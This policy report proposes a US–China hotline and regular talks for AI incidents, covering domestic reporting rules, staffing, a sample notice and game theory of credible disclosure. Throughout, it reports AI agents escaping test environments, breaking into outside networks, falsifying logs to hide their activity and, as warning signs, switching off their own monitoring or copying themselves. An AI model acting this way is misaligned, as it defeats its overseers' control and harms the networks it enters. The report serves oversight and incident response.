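The force could receive these reports. Because it is part of the White House, it could get a decision from the president quickly, and a foreign government might take its messages more seriously. But companies may hesitate to admit mistakes to a political office, and the next president could abolish it.

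The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, has staff who understand frontier models and have tested some before release. But developers work with it voluntarily, and it can't compel them to report. CISA has more experience of intrusions and takes reports around the clock, but mainly from the organisations under attack.

Triolo told VOA that the work would probably need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. CAISI seems the best suited of the three to judge what an agent has done, provided it gets a duty desk for nights and weekends. But it probably matters more that companies have only one federal office to call, and that this office doesn't treat the call as an ordinary report of a software flaw.

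### Reports that stop on the way

An incident report made to California may never reach the federal government. SB 53 allows state officials to forward these reports to federal officials but doesn't require it, and the 24-hour report could go to a local police force. The Office of Emergency Services will also report to the state legislature from 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, but an annual report would come far too late to help with an emergency. The two governments also disagree about state regulation of AI. Trump signed an executive order in 2025 to block state AI safety laws, and California has promised to defend its own.

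SB 53 also requires the Office of Emergency Services to restrict reports about the internal use of frontier models to people with "a specific need to know", according to the legal text on Counsel Stack. This is sensible because the reports may describe weaknesses that the company hasn't fixed. But an American duty officer would need permission to send part of a report to Beijing, and the law does not specify who could give it. Triolo thinks the durability of any US–China channel will depend on how the two governments protect sensitive information.

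Companies also have legal reasons to say little. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September and sued it on 16 November. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports his office's claim that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but hasn't answered detailed questions about those incidents. OpenAI replies that it has published technical and independent reports and notified the organisations affected. No court has tested the allegations. Still, if a state with subpoena powers can spend weeks asking for details, a federal office that relies on voluntary cooperation is unlikely to get them within an hour.

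A company that expects a lawsuit will also want its lawyers to read a notice before it goes out. Legislators could reduce this delay by barring regulators from using a prompt first notice as evidence against the company that sent it, while still letting them investigate the incident. Similarly, American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty.

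It is not always obvious which government would report an event. Developers in both countries, especially China, publish models that anybody can download and run. The Vanguard USA reports that in October the Canadian company Cohere said Alibaba's Qwen3.8 model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. If a Chinese model running on a Canadian company's machines broke into an American network, the Canadian company would have the logs, and Alibaba might not know about the break-in. Beijing could then honestly say that it had nothing to report, and Washington might not believe it.

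### Does domestic reporting have to come first?

Triolo argues that it does, and that the two governments cannot agree on a threshold for notifying each other until afterwards. The Medicare case is good evidence for this. If the portal had been Chinese and Washington had already promised to notify Beijing within an hour, the US government could have stayed silent for 83 days without breaking that promise, because it might have known nothing, and Beijing could not have told this from a cover-up.

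One reason to start sooner is that legislation takes time. State attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress in September asking it to regulate large models, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), but Congress would still have to pass a law. Even in Australia, where the government has already accepted the idea, ministers do not expect to bring a bill to parliament until 2027.

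Governments also learn of some incidents without any reporting law. The Hugging Face incident was public on 16 July. In late September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, so both agencies could check their own records. Armed forces run their own AI systems and don't need a company to tell them when one goes wrong. Experts told VOA that an initial exchange about recent incidents and safety practices would be enough to show that both sides were serious. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline eight years before they agreed on any event that required an urgent notice.

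Triolo is right about the hardest case, an escaped agent that only its developer has noticed, which is also where an early warning would help most. Governments therefore have reason to promise less at first, but they should still use the channel. Each could commit to passing on what its contact office knows and to answering questions about incidents that are already public. They could also use a scheduled meeting to explain what their companies must report, how quickly and to whom. Beijing would then understand that Washington may be silent only because nobody has told it about an incident.

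The first step at home doesn't have to be a statute either. According to an Australian official's email, OpenAI has said that it will publish incidents within six business days once they are ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. The White House could ask the six companies that signed its accord to promise to tell one federal office about incidents within hours, long before they publish anything. The White House couldn't enforce that promise, but two of the six, OpenAI and Anthropic, have already told the Australian parliament that they would accept a legal duty.

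## How should the regular meetings and the urgent channel be run?

After a company tells its government about an escaped agent, an official still has to write to the other country, and someone there has to be on duty to read the message. The United States and China have so far left their AI talks to trade negotiators and have not publicly named anyone to run the incident channel. It would probably be better for senior officials to protect the dialogue, foreign ministries to run the meetings, and a permanently staffed desk with technical specialists to handle urgent notices.

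### Who should host

As hosts, Bessent and He Lifeng have the advantage of direct access to their presidents. They have also met regularly for a year and a half to discuss tariffs, rare earths and TikTok, according to TTNews (2026), so they can add AI to trips they already make.

The drawback is that the AI talks then depend on the trade talks. Global Times reported that China's commerce ministry described the September session as part of the trade consultations. The truce behind those consultations runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If it lapses and the two men stop meeting, the AI talks will probably stop too, even if neither government has a complaint about them. AI could also get less attention when relations are good. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits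 Times that both sides might start with easier subjects, such as farm trade, to show results.

A different host would not keep chips out of the talks, however. No trade official led either delegation in Geneva in 2024, yet the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls, according to four participants quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Beijing would not see the State Department as much more neutral than the Treasury either, since both helped draft the chip curbs of November 2026, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

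The case for foreign ministries is that they already do this kind of work. Elmgren and Koh note that the State Department runs the American end of the nuclear risk reduction centre and has a new Bureau of Emerging Threats. In the Chinese foreign ministry, Sun Xiaobo heads the arms control department, coordinates AI affairs and has co-chaired an AI dialogue with Britain. But diplomats need technical help. In 2001 the Chinese ministry didn't answer the American embassy's calls, probably because it had no reliable information to give.

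That help could come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has testing agreements with the main American developers, and from the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI in China. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends frequent contact between such specialists. Both agencies would be good participants, but they are less suited to hosting. CAISI cannot speak for the US government on a possible attack. The Chinese regulator also polices what people say online, and Lonergan (2026) observes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that Beijing treats AI partly as a matter of "regime and party security". If the regulator set the agenda, it might want to discuss what American chatbots write about the Communist Party.

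Militaries are poorly suited to hosting the whole dialogue because Beijing has repeatedly suspended military talks. They still need their own arrangements, so that a navy that loses control of a drone can explain what happened without going through a trade ministry. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the US and China agreed in September to create the AI channel and to speed up work on military crisis communications. Godek and Elmgren propose adapting existing defence channels to cover military AI in the physical world.

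Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a more specific arrangement, an autonomous incidents agreement, in a 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank. Modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, it would set rules for how uncrewed ships and aircraft behave when they meet other countries' forces. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) reports that a commission on AI created by Congress suggested the same idea. Naval officers could run such an agreement well because it concerns encounters they already know how to discuss, but it would not cover incidents such as those involving a company's AI agent in a hospital network.

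A dedicated risk reduction centre looks like the best way to handle urgent notices. Elmgren and Koh suggest a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI, much as the American nuclear centre pairs a diplomat with a military officer. The obvious objection is cost, since a centre that received two urgent notices a year would have a lot of idle staff. Washington could avoid much of that cost by adding an AI desk to the nuclear centre, which is already staffed at night. Beijing would have to set up an equivalent desk, perhaps in the foreign ministry with staff on loan from the cyberspace regulator.

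Bessent and He could remain the dialogue's political sponsors, opening some sessions and stepping in when lower officials get stuck. But the governments should put in writing that the meetings and the desk will continue even if the trade consultations stop. Godek and Elmgren propose a workable structure in which a coordinating group has subgroups that include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. The company representatives should probably attend only the sessions on incidents, because competitors will say less about their tests in front of each other.

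### How often to meet

The Los Angeles Times reported that Anthropic's Mythos alarmed both governments in spring 2026. By September, OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra at its highest level of cyber capability. If officials had met only once a year, in May, they could have discussed Mythos within weeks but would have had to wait eight months to discuss Astra.

If events occur at random, the average delay before officials discuss them is half the interval between meetings. That is six months with annual meetings, three months with twice-yearly meetings and six weeks with quarterly ones. The longest delays are twice as long. An annual review suited the American and Soviet navies, whose ships changed slowly, but it is too slow for AI.

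Quarterly meetings of ministers would be too ambitious. The September session took four months to arrange, and it is still unclear whether the one promised for November took place. Ministers in the 2015 cyber dialogue were supposed to meet twice a year, but the dialogue lapsed once they lost interest. Each missed meeting also makes outsiders wonder what has gone wrong.

Technical officials can meet more often than senior officials because they need less ceremony. They could hold four sessions a year, two of them by video. The two governments already do formal business by video, which is how their new Board of Trade held its first meeting on 13 November, according to The Straits Times. Senior officials would meet twice a year, straight after a technical session, so that they have specific proposals to decide on. Both sides should set the dates a year ahead and agree to hold the technical session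 even if the senior one doesn't take place. The monthly written summary of minor events would continue between meetings.

This is a lot of contact for two governments that have confirmed one AI session since 2024. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship can bear. If he is right, the quarterly technical sessions are the part to keep, because they require the fewest concessions.

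### What to put in the standing update

Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that the talks focus on extreme risks, starting with how to test models for them. It compares such tests to the crash tests that cars go through before sale, except that an AI model changes after release as developers update it and users discover what else it can do. Brookings is more cautious about what the talks can achieve, and proposes a regular exchange of information and research on assessing models that doesn't require concessions from either side. The two proposals are broadly compatible, because officials can compare testing methods without bargaining over them.

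A fixed agenda would save the two sides from negotiating one before every session:

| Item | What each government brings | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | How developers isolate a test, what kinds of task they set and how they judge the results | The test questions and any software flaws behind them |
| Danger thresholds | The levels at which developers add safeguards, and estimates of when a model may reach the next one | Scores of unreleased models |
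| Incidents since the last meeting | Urgent notices, plus counts of escapes and near misses by cause | Names of companies whose incidents stayed inside their own networks |
| Human judgement | Which decisions a person must make, and what that person must be able to see and stop | Military plans |
| Contacts | Changes of staff, telephone numbers and authority to answer questions | Nothing |
| Domestic rules | What developers must do before testing and release, and what they must report afterwards | Drafts that are not yet public |

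*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Bessent named two of these items, testing and human judgement, in his speech of 10 November. The best testing topic to start with is how to stop an agent from escaping during a test. Describing how to cut a test machine off from the internet helps the other country avoid such accidents without revealing anything about what a model can break into.

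Human judgement is a harder topic because the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions has no published text. Officers from both countries could take a few cases, such as an air defence battery under attack, and write down in both languages what the human has to do in each one. This would either give vague words like "involved" an agreed meaning or show that the two sides disagree about them.

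Early warning signs belong in the discussion of danger thresholds. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* describes a method for detecting loss of control that borrows from intelligence work, in which analysts decide in advance which signals to watch for. The American institute's staff presented it at forums in Shanghai and Beijing in 2026. For AI, the list of signals might include an agent switching off its own monitoring or copying itself to a new machine. The two governments could compare their lists without saying which models had shown these signs.

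Ruhl goes further and proposes that governments notify each other of major training runs and new military systems that use AI. He modelled this on the missile launch notices in the 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. In 2024 he pointed out that an executive order by President Biden already required companies to tell the US government about large training runs. President Trump has since revoked that order, so the US government might have no information to pass on. Sharing rough estimates at a scheduled meeting is a more realistic goal.

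Counts of escapes and near misses would show whether a problem was becoming more common, as case counts do for a disease. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, prefers comparing AI risk to disease rather than to arms control. The disease comparison suits these counts, provided both sides count in the same way. Shoker and colleagues' 2023 workshop also recommended sharing evaluations, publishing documents that describe a model's abilities and limits, and holding joint exercises. The regular update can include the evaluations and documents, while the urgent channel needs the joint exercises.

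The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin, calls the incident channel a good first step but points out that notices help only after something has gone wrong. He thinks the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, and he says an idea that has become American policy stands in the way. The governments could discuss this without having identical rules. Each could explain which checks it requires, which it only recommends, and who sees the results.

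The discussion should start with what a developer must do before it first gives an agent tools and a network connection. The break-ins at the Medicare portal and Hugging Face, and Anthropic's three breaches, all happened during training or tests, so duties that began at release would have prevented none of them.

China partly shares this gap. The technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that China's binding rules apply mainly to companies that offer AI services to the public. Newer Chinese guidance mentions models that deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, and it recommends safety checks during training, but developers don't have to follow it. American executives have proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, but the law doesn't require that either. Neither government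 would therefore have to defend a finished system of rules against the other's.

### Staffing the urgent channel

Each desk should have two people on duty at all times, one to handle messages and a technical specialist to judge what they mean. Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington, so news sent from an American office in the afternoon arrives in China in the middle of the night. Filling both positions takes 336 staff hours a week, which requires at least nine people on 40-hour weeks, or about a dozen with leave and training. One person on every shift should read the other country's language well.

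The duty officer also needs permission to send a first message without asking a minister. That permission may be the hardest part to get, particularly in Beijing, where the central leadership decided even the tactics during the EP-3 crisis of 2001. A fixed form makes the permission easier to grant, because leaders can approve the wording months in advance and the officer only fills in the facts.

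Each government should name a second office and an embassy official who will answer the phone at night. If nobody acknowledges a message within 15 minutes, the sender calls the second office. If there is still no acknowledgment after an hour, the sender contacts the embassy and the other leader's staff.

Ruhl would accept either a new line for AI or an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing lines. He cites reports that the American military used the Defense Telephone Link in 2020 to reassure Chinese commanders who feared an attack. That link is far too slow to be the main line for AI. The link between the American and Chinese presidents is a reasonable last resort.

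Kelly and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology advised Washington and Beijing to get into the habit of talking first. The institute is also developing CATALINK, a communication system designed to keep working in a crisis and open to countries around the world. Equipment should not be the first priority, because broken equipment caused none of the notification failures between 1995 and 2023. But AI adds a new reason to worry about equipment, because an agent loose in a country's networks might disable or read the email that officials would use to discuss it. The desks therefore need at least one line that doesn't run over the public internet.

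They also need a way to confirm who wrote a message. VOA noted that the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified logs to hide their activity, and a capable agent could also try to forge a notice. A code that the two desks exchange in person, or a call back to a known number, would make forgery much harder.

### The form and the clock

Translation and drafting slowed replies on the Moscow hotline in 1967. A bilingual form with numbered lines removes much of that delay because the standard phrases already exist in both languages, and staff translate only the few sentences that describe the event.

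The drafters could build on existing work on incident reporting. OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* sets out a common format for reports. A presentation published by NIST describes a draft international standard, ISO/IEC 25870, that turns this format into a minimum set of facts for describing an incident. The standard may suit China better, because China belongs to the international standards body but not to the OECD. The standard does not cover how to run a reporting system, so the governments would have to write that procedure themselves.

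Full report formats require more information than a sender will have in the first hour. According to Future of Life Institute (2025), a company's report under the European code of practice covers the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's part in it, the corrective action and the root cause. A first message should instead separate what the sender has confirmed, what it assumes and what it doesn't know, and give a time for the next message.

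Companies' reports to regulators mostly go one way (Frontier Model Forum, 2026), but governments need to reply to each other. The recipient of a notice should acknowledge it within 15 minutes, which confirms only that a person has read it. The recipient may then ask questions, and the sender should respond to each within four hours with an answer, "not known" or a refusal, since even a refusal confirms that the question arrived.

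The desks should exchange a short test message every day, at varying hours. Once a month, they should practise with the complete form. Twice a year, a longer drill should include an AI company, the cybersecurity agencies and whoever has the authority to wake a leader, because a quick reply from the desk doesn't show that the news would reach them. At least one drill a year should include a first message that turns out to be wrong, so that staff get used to corrections.

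### One notice, from hour 0 to hour 72

In the following invented example, the developer is in country B, and country A, whose company caused the hospital accident, receives the notice. The developer has been testing an agent on a copy of a shipping port's booking system. The clock starts at 02:00 on 14 March, Universal Time, when the company telephones B's desk. B sends this message 40 minutes later:

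> NOTICE B-03, MESSAGE 1. REAL EVENT, NOT AN EXERCISE.
>
> 1. Time sent: 14 March, 02:40 UTC. This office learned of the event at 02:00 UTC.
> 2. Reason for notice: An AI system is acting outside its operators' authority and can reach outside networks. The operators have not confirmed that every copy has stopped.
> 3. Confirmed: An AI agent left a test environment at Harbour Systems, a private company, at 22:50 UTC on 13 March. The company noticed at 00:30 and stopped one copy at 01:15.
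> 4. Assumed: An error in the network settings let the agent out.
> 5. Not known: We do not know how many other copies are running or whether any has entered systems in your country.
> 6. Government role: We have found none. We are still checking with our armed forces.
> 7. Technical data: We attach 14 network addresses and three account names that the agent used.
> 8. Requests: Please search port and shipping networks for these addresses, keep the logs and tell us of any match.
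> 9. Next message: By 06:40 UTC, even if we have nothing new.
> 10. Contact: Duty officer on line 1, backup on line 2.

The rest of the exchange might go like this:

| Hour | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0:50 | A's duty officer acknowledges the message |
| 1:30 | A's cybersecurity agency and military watch centre both confirm that they have the addresses |
| 2:30 | A asks how many copies the company started, whether the armed forces took part and what the model can do |
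| 4:40 | B replies that the company started six copies and has stopped four, that the armed forces had no part, and that the agent took no passwords. It declines to describe the model's abilities |
| 9:00 | A finds one of the addresses in the records of a container port, where someone has altered bookings |
| 11:00 | B explains how the agent got in, and the port closes the accounts it used |
| 20:00 | B corrects its second message: the agent did copy passwords |
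| 30:00 | The company stops the last copy, and B explains how it checked |
| 48:00 | The port has restored its bookings, and A has seen no further activity since hour 30 |
| 72:00 | B sends a written summary, and the two desks close the urgent phase |

In line 9, B promises a message by 06:40, so A's officials have no reason to read anything into the hours of silence before it. Line 6 is less reassuring than a flat denial, but it is all that B's desk can honestly say after 40 minutes. The fuller answer arrives two hours after A asks for it.

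The mistake about passwords resembles the one OpenAI made over the Medicare portal, though the correction takes about 15 hours instead of 18 days. The port still loses time, because its staff could have changed the passwords that morning. B should have listed the passwords under "not known" in the second message.

A president doesn't need to be told about altered bookings at a container port. But if A's watch centre had found one of the addresses in a nuclear command network, its officer would have called the military line and the leader's office at once. This follows Melanie Sisson's advice that such news should quickly reach both leaders.

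After hour 72, the desks could adopt the schedule in the European code, with an update every four weeks until the case is resolved and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. B would not have to give A a full account of the cause until the final report.

### From the notice to the next meeting

The technical officials go through every urgent notice at their next quarterly session, as Godek and Elmgren's proposal for joint reviews would require. They need to establish how long the company took to call the desk, whether the desk met its deadline, where the message went inside the receiving government, and whether anyone there acted on it. In the port example, they would find that Harbour Systems waited 90 minutes after noticing the escape, and that A's first question was about the number of copies. The form should therefore have a line for that number.

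They then check whether the trigger still works. It is probably too broad if recipients acted on fewer than half of the immediate notices over a year, and it may be too narrow if either government learned from the press about an event it would have wanted to hear about directly. If the monthly summaries show a run of minor escapes with the same cause, that may justify moving such escapes into the urgent category.

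The technical officials propose changes, and the senior officials accept or reject them at their twice-yearly meeting. If a new trigger can't wait that long, the two desks should be able to add it for up to six months by exchanging messages, after which it expires unless the senior officials confirm it. Removing a trigger should always require a decision at the senior officials' meeting, because a government that wanted to hide something would have a reason to rush the removal.

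If a quarter passes without a notice, the officials should use the session to review a public incident that neither government reported. Each side should explain what the staff at its desk knew at the time.

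## Would a rival believe a notice, and could sending one do harm?

A quarter without a notice can mean that no accident happened, that no company told its government about one, or that the government kept quiet. The other country has to guess which, based on how often it expects its rival to learn of accidents and report them. A notice that does arrive is credible mainly where the recipient can check it. Sending a notice can also do harm, but most of the danger comes from announcing what a model can do, and much less from reporting an accident.

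### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the recipient can't verify it. In the hospital example, country A's assurance that no government body was involved is cheap talk, because A would say the same if it had ordered an attack.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled how much a well-informed sender can convey to a recipient who wants something different. In their model, the sender reports only the broad category her information falls into, and her messages are more informative when the two sides' interests are closer.

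To see why, suppose the severity of accidents is rated from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. B wants its response to match the true level, but A always wants a response 10 points milder. If A sent exact figures, it would have a reason to subtract 10 points. B would learn to add them back, A would subtract more, and the figures would soon mean nothing.

Two categories can still work. Suppose A calls accidents below 70 "minor" and those above 70 "serious". B answers "minor" with a response of 35 and "serious" with 85, the midpoints of the two ranges. For an accident of exactly 70, A wants a response of 60, which is 25 points from either, so it doesn't care which word it uses. For any other accident, A prefers the response to the accurate word, so it gains nothing by lying. If A wanted responses only 5 points milder than B does, three categories would work. If it wanted them 25 or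 more points milder, it would call every accident minor and B would ignore the word.

This favours a few broad tiers over a detailed severity score, and suggests that rivals can talk more usefully about accidents than about capabilities. After an accident, both governments usually want the damage to stop, and B can assume that A will play the accident down a little. When describing its models' capabilities, A may want to look weaker to avoid alarming B, or stronger to deter it, so B doesn't know which way to correct.

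### What silence means

Other models cover senders who can withhold information but can't lie, because the recipient can verify whatever they disclose. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this approach to separate 1981 papers by the economists Grossman and Milgrom. They showed that such a sender may end up disclosing everything.

Suppose ten companies each hold a different audited safety grade, from 1 to 10. The company with a 10 publishes its grade. Customers then expect the silent companies to average 5, so the company with a 9 publishes too. The company with an 8 does the same, and so on, until only the company with a 1 is left. It has nothing to gain by publishing, because customers can already infer its grade from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

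*Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) explains that unravelling requires that disclosure is free and that everyone knows the sender has the information. The sender must also be able to prove any true claim, according to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019). *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why managers still withhold news. In one, shareholders can't tell whether a silent manager has no news or is hiding it, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and seem uninformed.

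Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, combine this with the other common explanation for silence, that disclosure is costly. They assume that the cost varies and that outsiders can't see it, and they treat an uninformed manager as one whose cost is infinite. When they applied the model to companies' earnings forecasts, they found many forecasts contained bad news, which classical models without varying costs rule out. A government's costs probably vary too. It might report an escaped agent readily in a quiet month but hesitate in the week before a summit, and its rival wouldn't know how costly a particular notice had been.

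Unravelling starts when the sender with the best news discloses it. With AI accidents, the best news is that nothing went wrong, and no government can prove that, so unravelling can't begin. B therefore has to judge A's silence by how often A normally reports.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a serious event happens in country A in 10% of quarters and that A never sends a false notice. In 1,000 quarters, 100 have a serious event. If A reports 80% of the events, 920 quarters pass without a notice, and 20 of those contain a serious event. When no notice arrives, country B's estimate of the chance of a serious event that quarter therefore falls from 10% to about 2%. If A reports only 20% of the events, 980 quarters pass without a notice and 80 of those contain a serious event, so B's estimate falls only to about 8%.

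In general, if *p* is the probability of a serious event and *r* is the share of events that A reports, the probability after silence is

*p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*).

The difference grows over a year:

| B's estimate | A reports 80% of events | A reports 20% of events |
|---|---|---|
| Serious event in a quarter, before B knows whether A will send a notice | 10% | 10% |
| Serious event in a quarter that passed without a notice | 2% | 8% |
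| At least one serious event in four such quarters | 8% | 29% |

With no reporting, the last figure would be 34%, so B learns very little from a year of silence by a government that reports 20% of events.

The reporting rate depends on how often A's government learns of an event and how often it then tells B. A government that learns of 25% of serious events and passes on 80% of those reports 20% of all serious events. A government that learns of every event but hides four out of five has the same reporting rate. After a quarter with no notices, B would estimate an 8% chance that a serious event had occurred in either case, although the first government usually fails to report because it doesn't know about the event, while the second is hiding it.

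If the uninformed government passed a law that let it hear of every serious event, and it still told B about 80% of them, its silence would lower B's estimate to 2%. A domestic reporting law would therefore make a government's silence more believable, if B knew about the law and thought companies obeyed it. This is another reason for the two governments to explain their reporting rules to each other at the regular meetings.

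News from outsiders doesn't always show what a government's silence means. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study by Libgober, Michaeli and Wiedman, in which investors discount outside news that may affect a company if its managers offer no guidance, because they aren't sure the news is relevant. Beijing would have the same difficulty if a security firm reported odd traffic from an American laboratory and Washington said nothing. Asking Washington, under a rule that requires an answer, would be better than trying to interpret the silence.

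### False notices and how to check them

Country A could attack a hospital in Country B and then send a notice blaming a runaway AI agent. B might delay its response for a day while the attackers finished the attack. A could also blame a private company for something its own officials had ordered, or raise a false alarm to see how B searches its networks.

A can tell the same lies through its ambassador, so the channel doesn't create the danger, though an official form may make a lie more persuasive. The form also calls for details, some of which are hard for a liar to provide. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that B thinks an accident is 70% likely and an attack 30% likely, and that A would send a reassuring message after 80% of accidents and 40% of attacks. When the message arrives, B should raise its estimate of an accident from 70% to 82%.

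Suppose the message includes a complete list of the addresses and stolen passwords that the agent used. A real attacker who gave these away would lose access to the hospital's network, so A might send such a message after only 4% of attacks. If A still sent one after 80% of accidents, B's estimate would rise to 98%. The list would also help B's technicians, which is a good reason to include it in the first message. But B would have to be confident that the list was complete, because an attacker could give up a few addresses and keep the rest.

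B can check the times and addresses in a notice against its own logs, but it can't use them to confirm a statement that every copy has stopped. It can only watch for further activity. A's officials could also pass on a false record in good faith, because agents can falsify logs, as those that broke into Hugging Face did. The officials therefore need evidence from outside the company as well.

Network operators, cloud companies and security firms hold some of that evidence. Intelligence agencies and journalists may have more. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) describes a network of more than 280 websites, linked to Russian military intelligence, that planted Kremlin-aligned disinformation for AI developers to collect as training data. Intelligence analysts, investigative journalists and independent media auditors identified the group of incidents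 that included this one, without using records from the AI systems. The case shows that AI companies are not always the best source of evidence, although an escaped agent leaves different traces, and perhaps fewer.

Independent evaluators inside the companies could also confirm a timeline. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed giving outside evaluators employee-level access while a model is in training, according to The Indian Express. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but neither country's rules give outsiders a continuing role inside a laboratory. Beijing might also doubt an evaluator who worked in an American company's offices under American law. It would probably have more trust in confirmation from a firm in a third country, such as the operator of the servers the agent had used.

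A government that often sends accurate notices will find it easier to persuade its rival in an emergency. If A sent two urgent notices a year, B would need many years to judge A's honesty. The monthly summaries of minor events could help, because B could check the few events that had left traces in its own networks or in public sources. A might report small events truthfully so that B would believe a large lie later, but A would first have to disclose many real accidents.

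### What a notice gives away

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that cooperation can expose sensitive information about strategic technology and help a rival improve its own AI. B learns from even a short accident notice that one of A's companies has an agent that can get out of a particular kind of test, and the addresses in the notice may show where the company rents servers. When B replies that it has found a match, A learns something about B's monitoring.

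*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that some former American officials see an advantage in talks because they would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument may help to persuade Congress, but Chinese officials can read it too, and they have no reason to supply intelligence without getting something in return. *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard professor who studies science and technology policy, doubts that China would want a discussion that drew attention to its spying.

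A partial remedy is to limit the notice to what the recipient needs to act. B needs to know when the agent escaped, which outside systems it reached, whether it is still running and what to search for. It doesn't need the model's size, its training method, its test scores or the instructions its developer gave it. Officials can decide in advance which facts count as safety information and which count as details of the model, so that the duty officer doesn't have to argue about it with a company's lawyers during an emergency.

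The division is harder when an agent has used a previously unknown software flaw. The flaw shows what the model can find, and A's intelligence agencies may want to exploit it, but B's hospitals stay exposed until somebody repairs it. A could tell B which service to switch off and give the technical details only to the software's maker, who can then repair the flaw for everyone. A's spies could then no longer use the flaw, so in some cases A would probably choose to keep it secret.

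The form can also state that a notice is not an admission of fault. This should make companies and governments less afraid to send one, and B can still claim compensation through other means. But the disclaimer shouldn't replace the line about the government's role, because a notice without that line would look like a cover story.

### Races and sabotage

News of a breakthrough might make a rival hurry. *Racing to the precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models several teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can improve their chances of winning by skimping on safety. In the model, the danger increases as the teams learn more about each other.

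*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies this result. Rivals compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but cut corners on safety to win if they discover that they are close. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a later presentation of the same model, finds that races are usually more dangerous when they are more "decisive", meaning that a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely.

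The model is not reassuring about the United States and China. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, said the United States has an advantage in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence, wins", which describes a very decisive race. If Washington told Beijing about a breakthrough, Chinese leaders could easily conclude that the race was close and that second place was worthless. Real governments consider more than the states in these models do, so this is a reason for caution rather than a forecast.

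A rival that thought it was too late to catch up might attack instead. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) cites a war game in which countries that had fallen behind regularly entered direct military conflict. The game's designers thought such a country would probably feel justified in doing so if no treaty protected its autonomy after the leader's breakthrough.

Several works that take sabotage seriously recommend more openness. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states locked in a standoff over AI have a reason to adopt transparency and verification, which reduce the risk of sabotage or a pre-emptive attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says the stability of such a standoff depends partly on how well countries can see each other's progress. It suggests that fairly weak security at AI projects might help by letting countries spy on each other, though it says security must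 still be good enough to stop others stealing the models.

Other proposals would increase openness in steps. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recommends setting up secure communication channels early so that states don't mistake rapid progress for preparations to attack. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that governments tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their unreleased systems are. According to the paper, these disclosures would help governments prepare for verification and judge when to restrain development together.

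These arguments support regular exchanges much better than urgent capability notices. If officials compare estimates every quarter, they can adjust to a rival's progress in small steps. An urgent notice that a laboratory has just crossed a threshold reveals when, and perhaps where, it happened, and the recipient may think it has only weeks to act. Sharing a list of data centres is also risky, because an attacker could use it to choose targets. The two governments could start with rough estimates of when a capability might appear and leave out the location of the work, at least until they have some protection against sabotage.

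An accident notice carries much less of this risk because it reports a failure. It may still reveal an ability the recipient hadn't suspected, but it makes the sender look careless as well as advanced, and the recipient can put the news to good use.

### The dispute over chips

Either government could use the AI talks as leverage in another dispute, most obviously the one over chips. Bessent leads the talks for Washington, and the Los Angeles Times reports that he spent months pushing for the export rule of 16 November. The rule requires overseas data centres that serve customers in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba to identify their end users before they get access to advanced chips. It also adds licensing requirements for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

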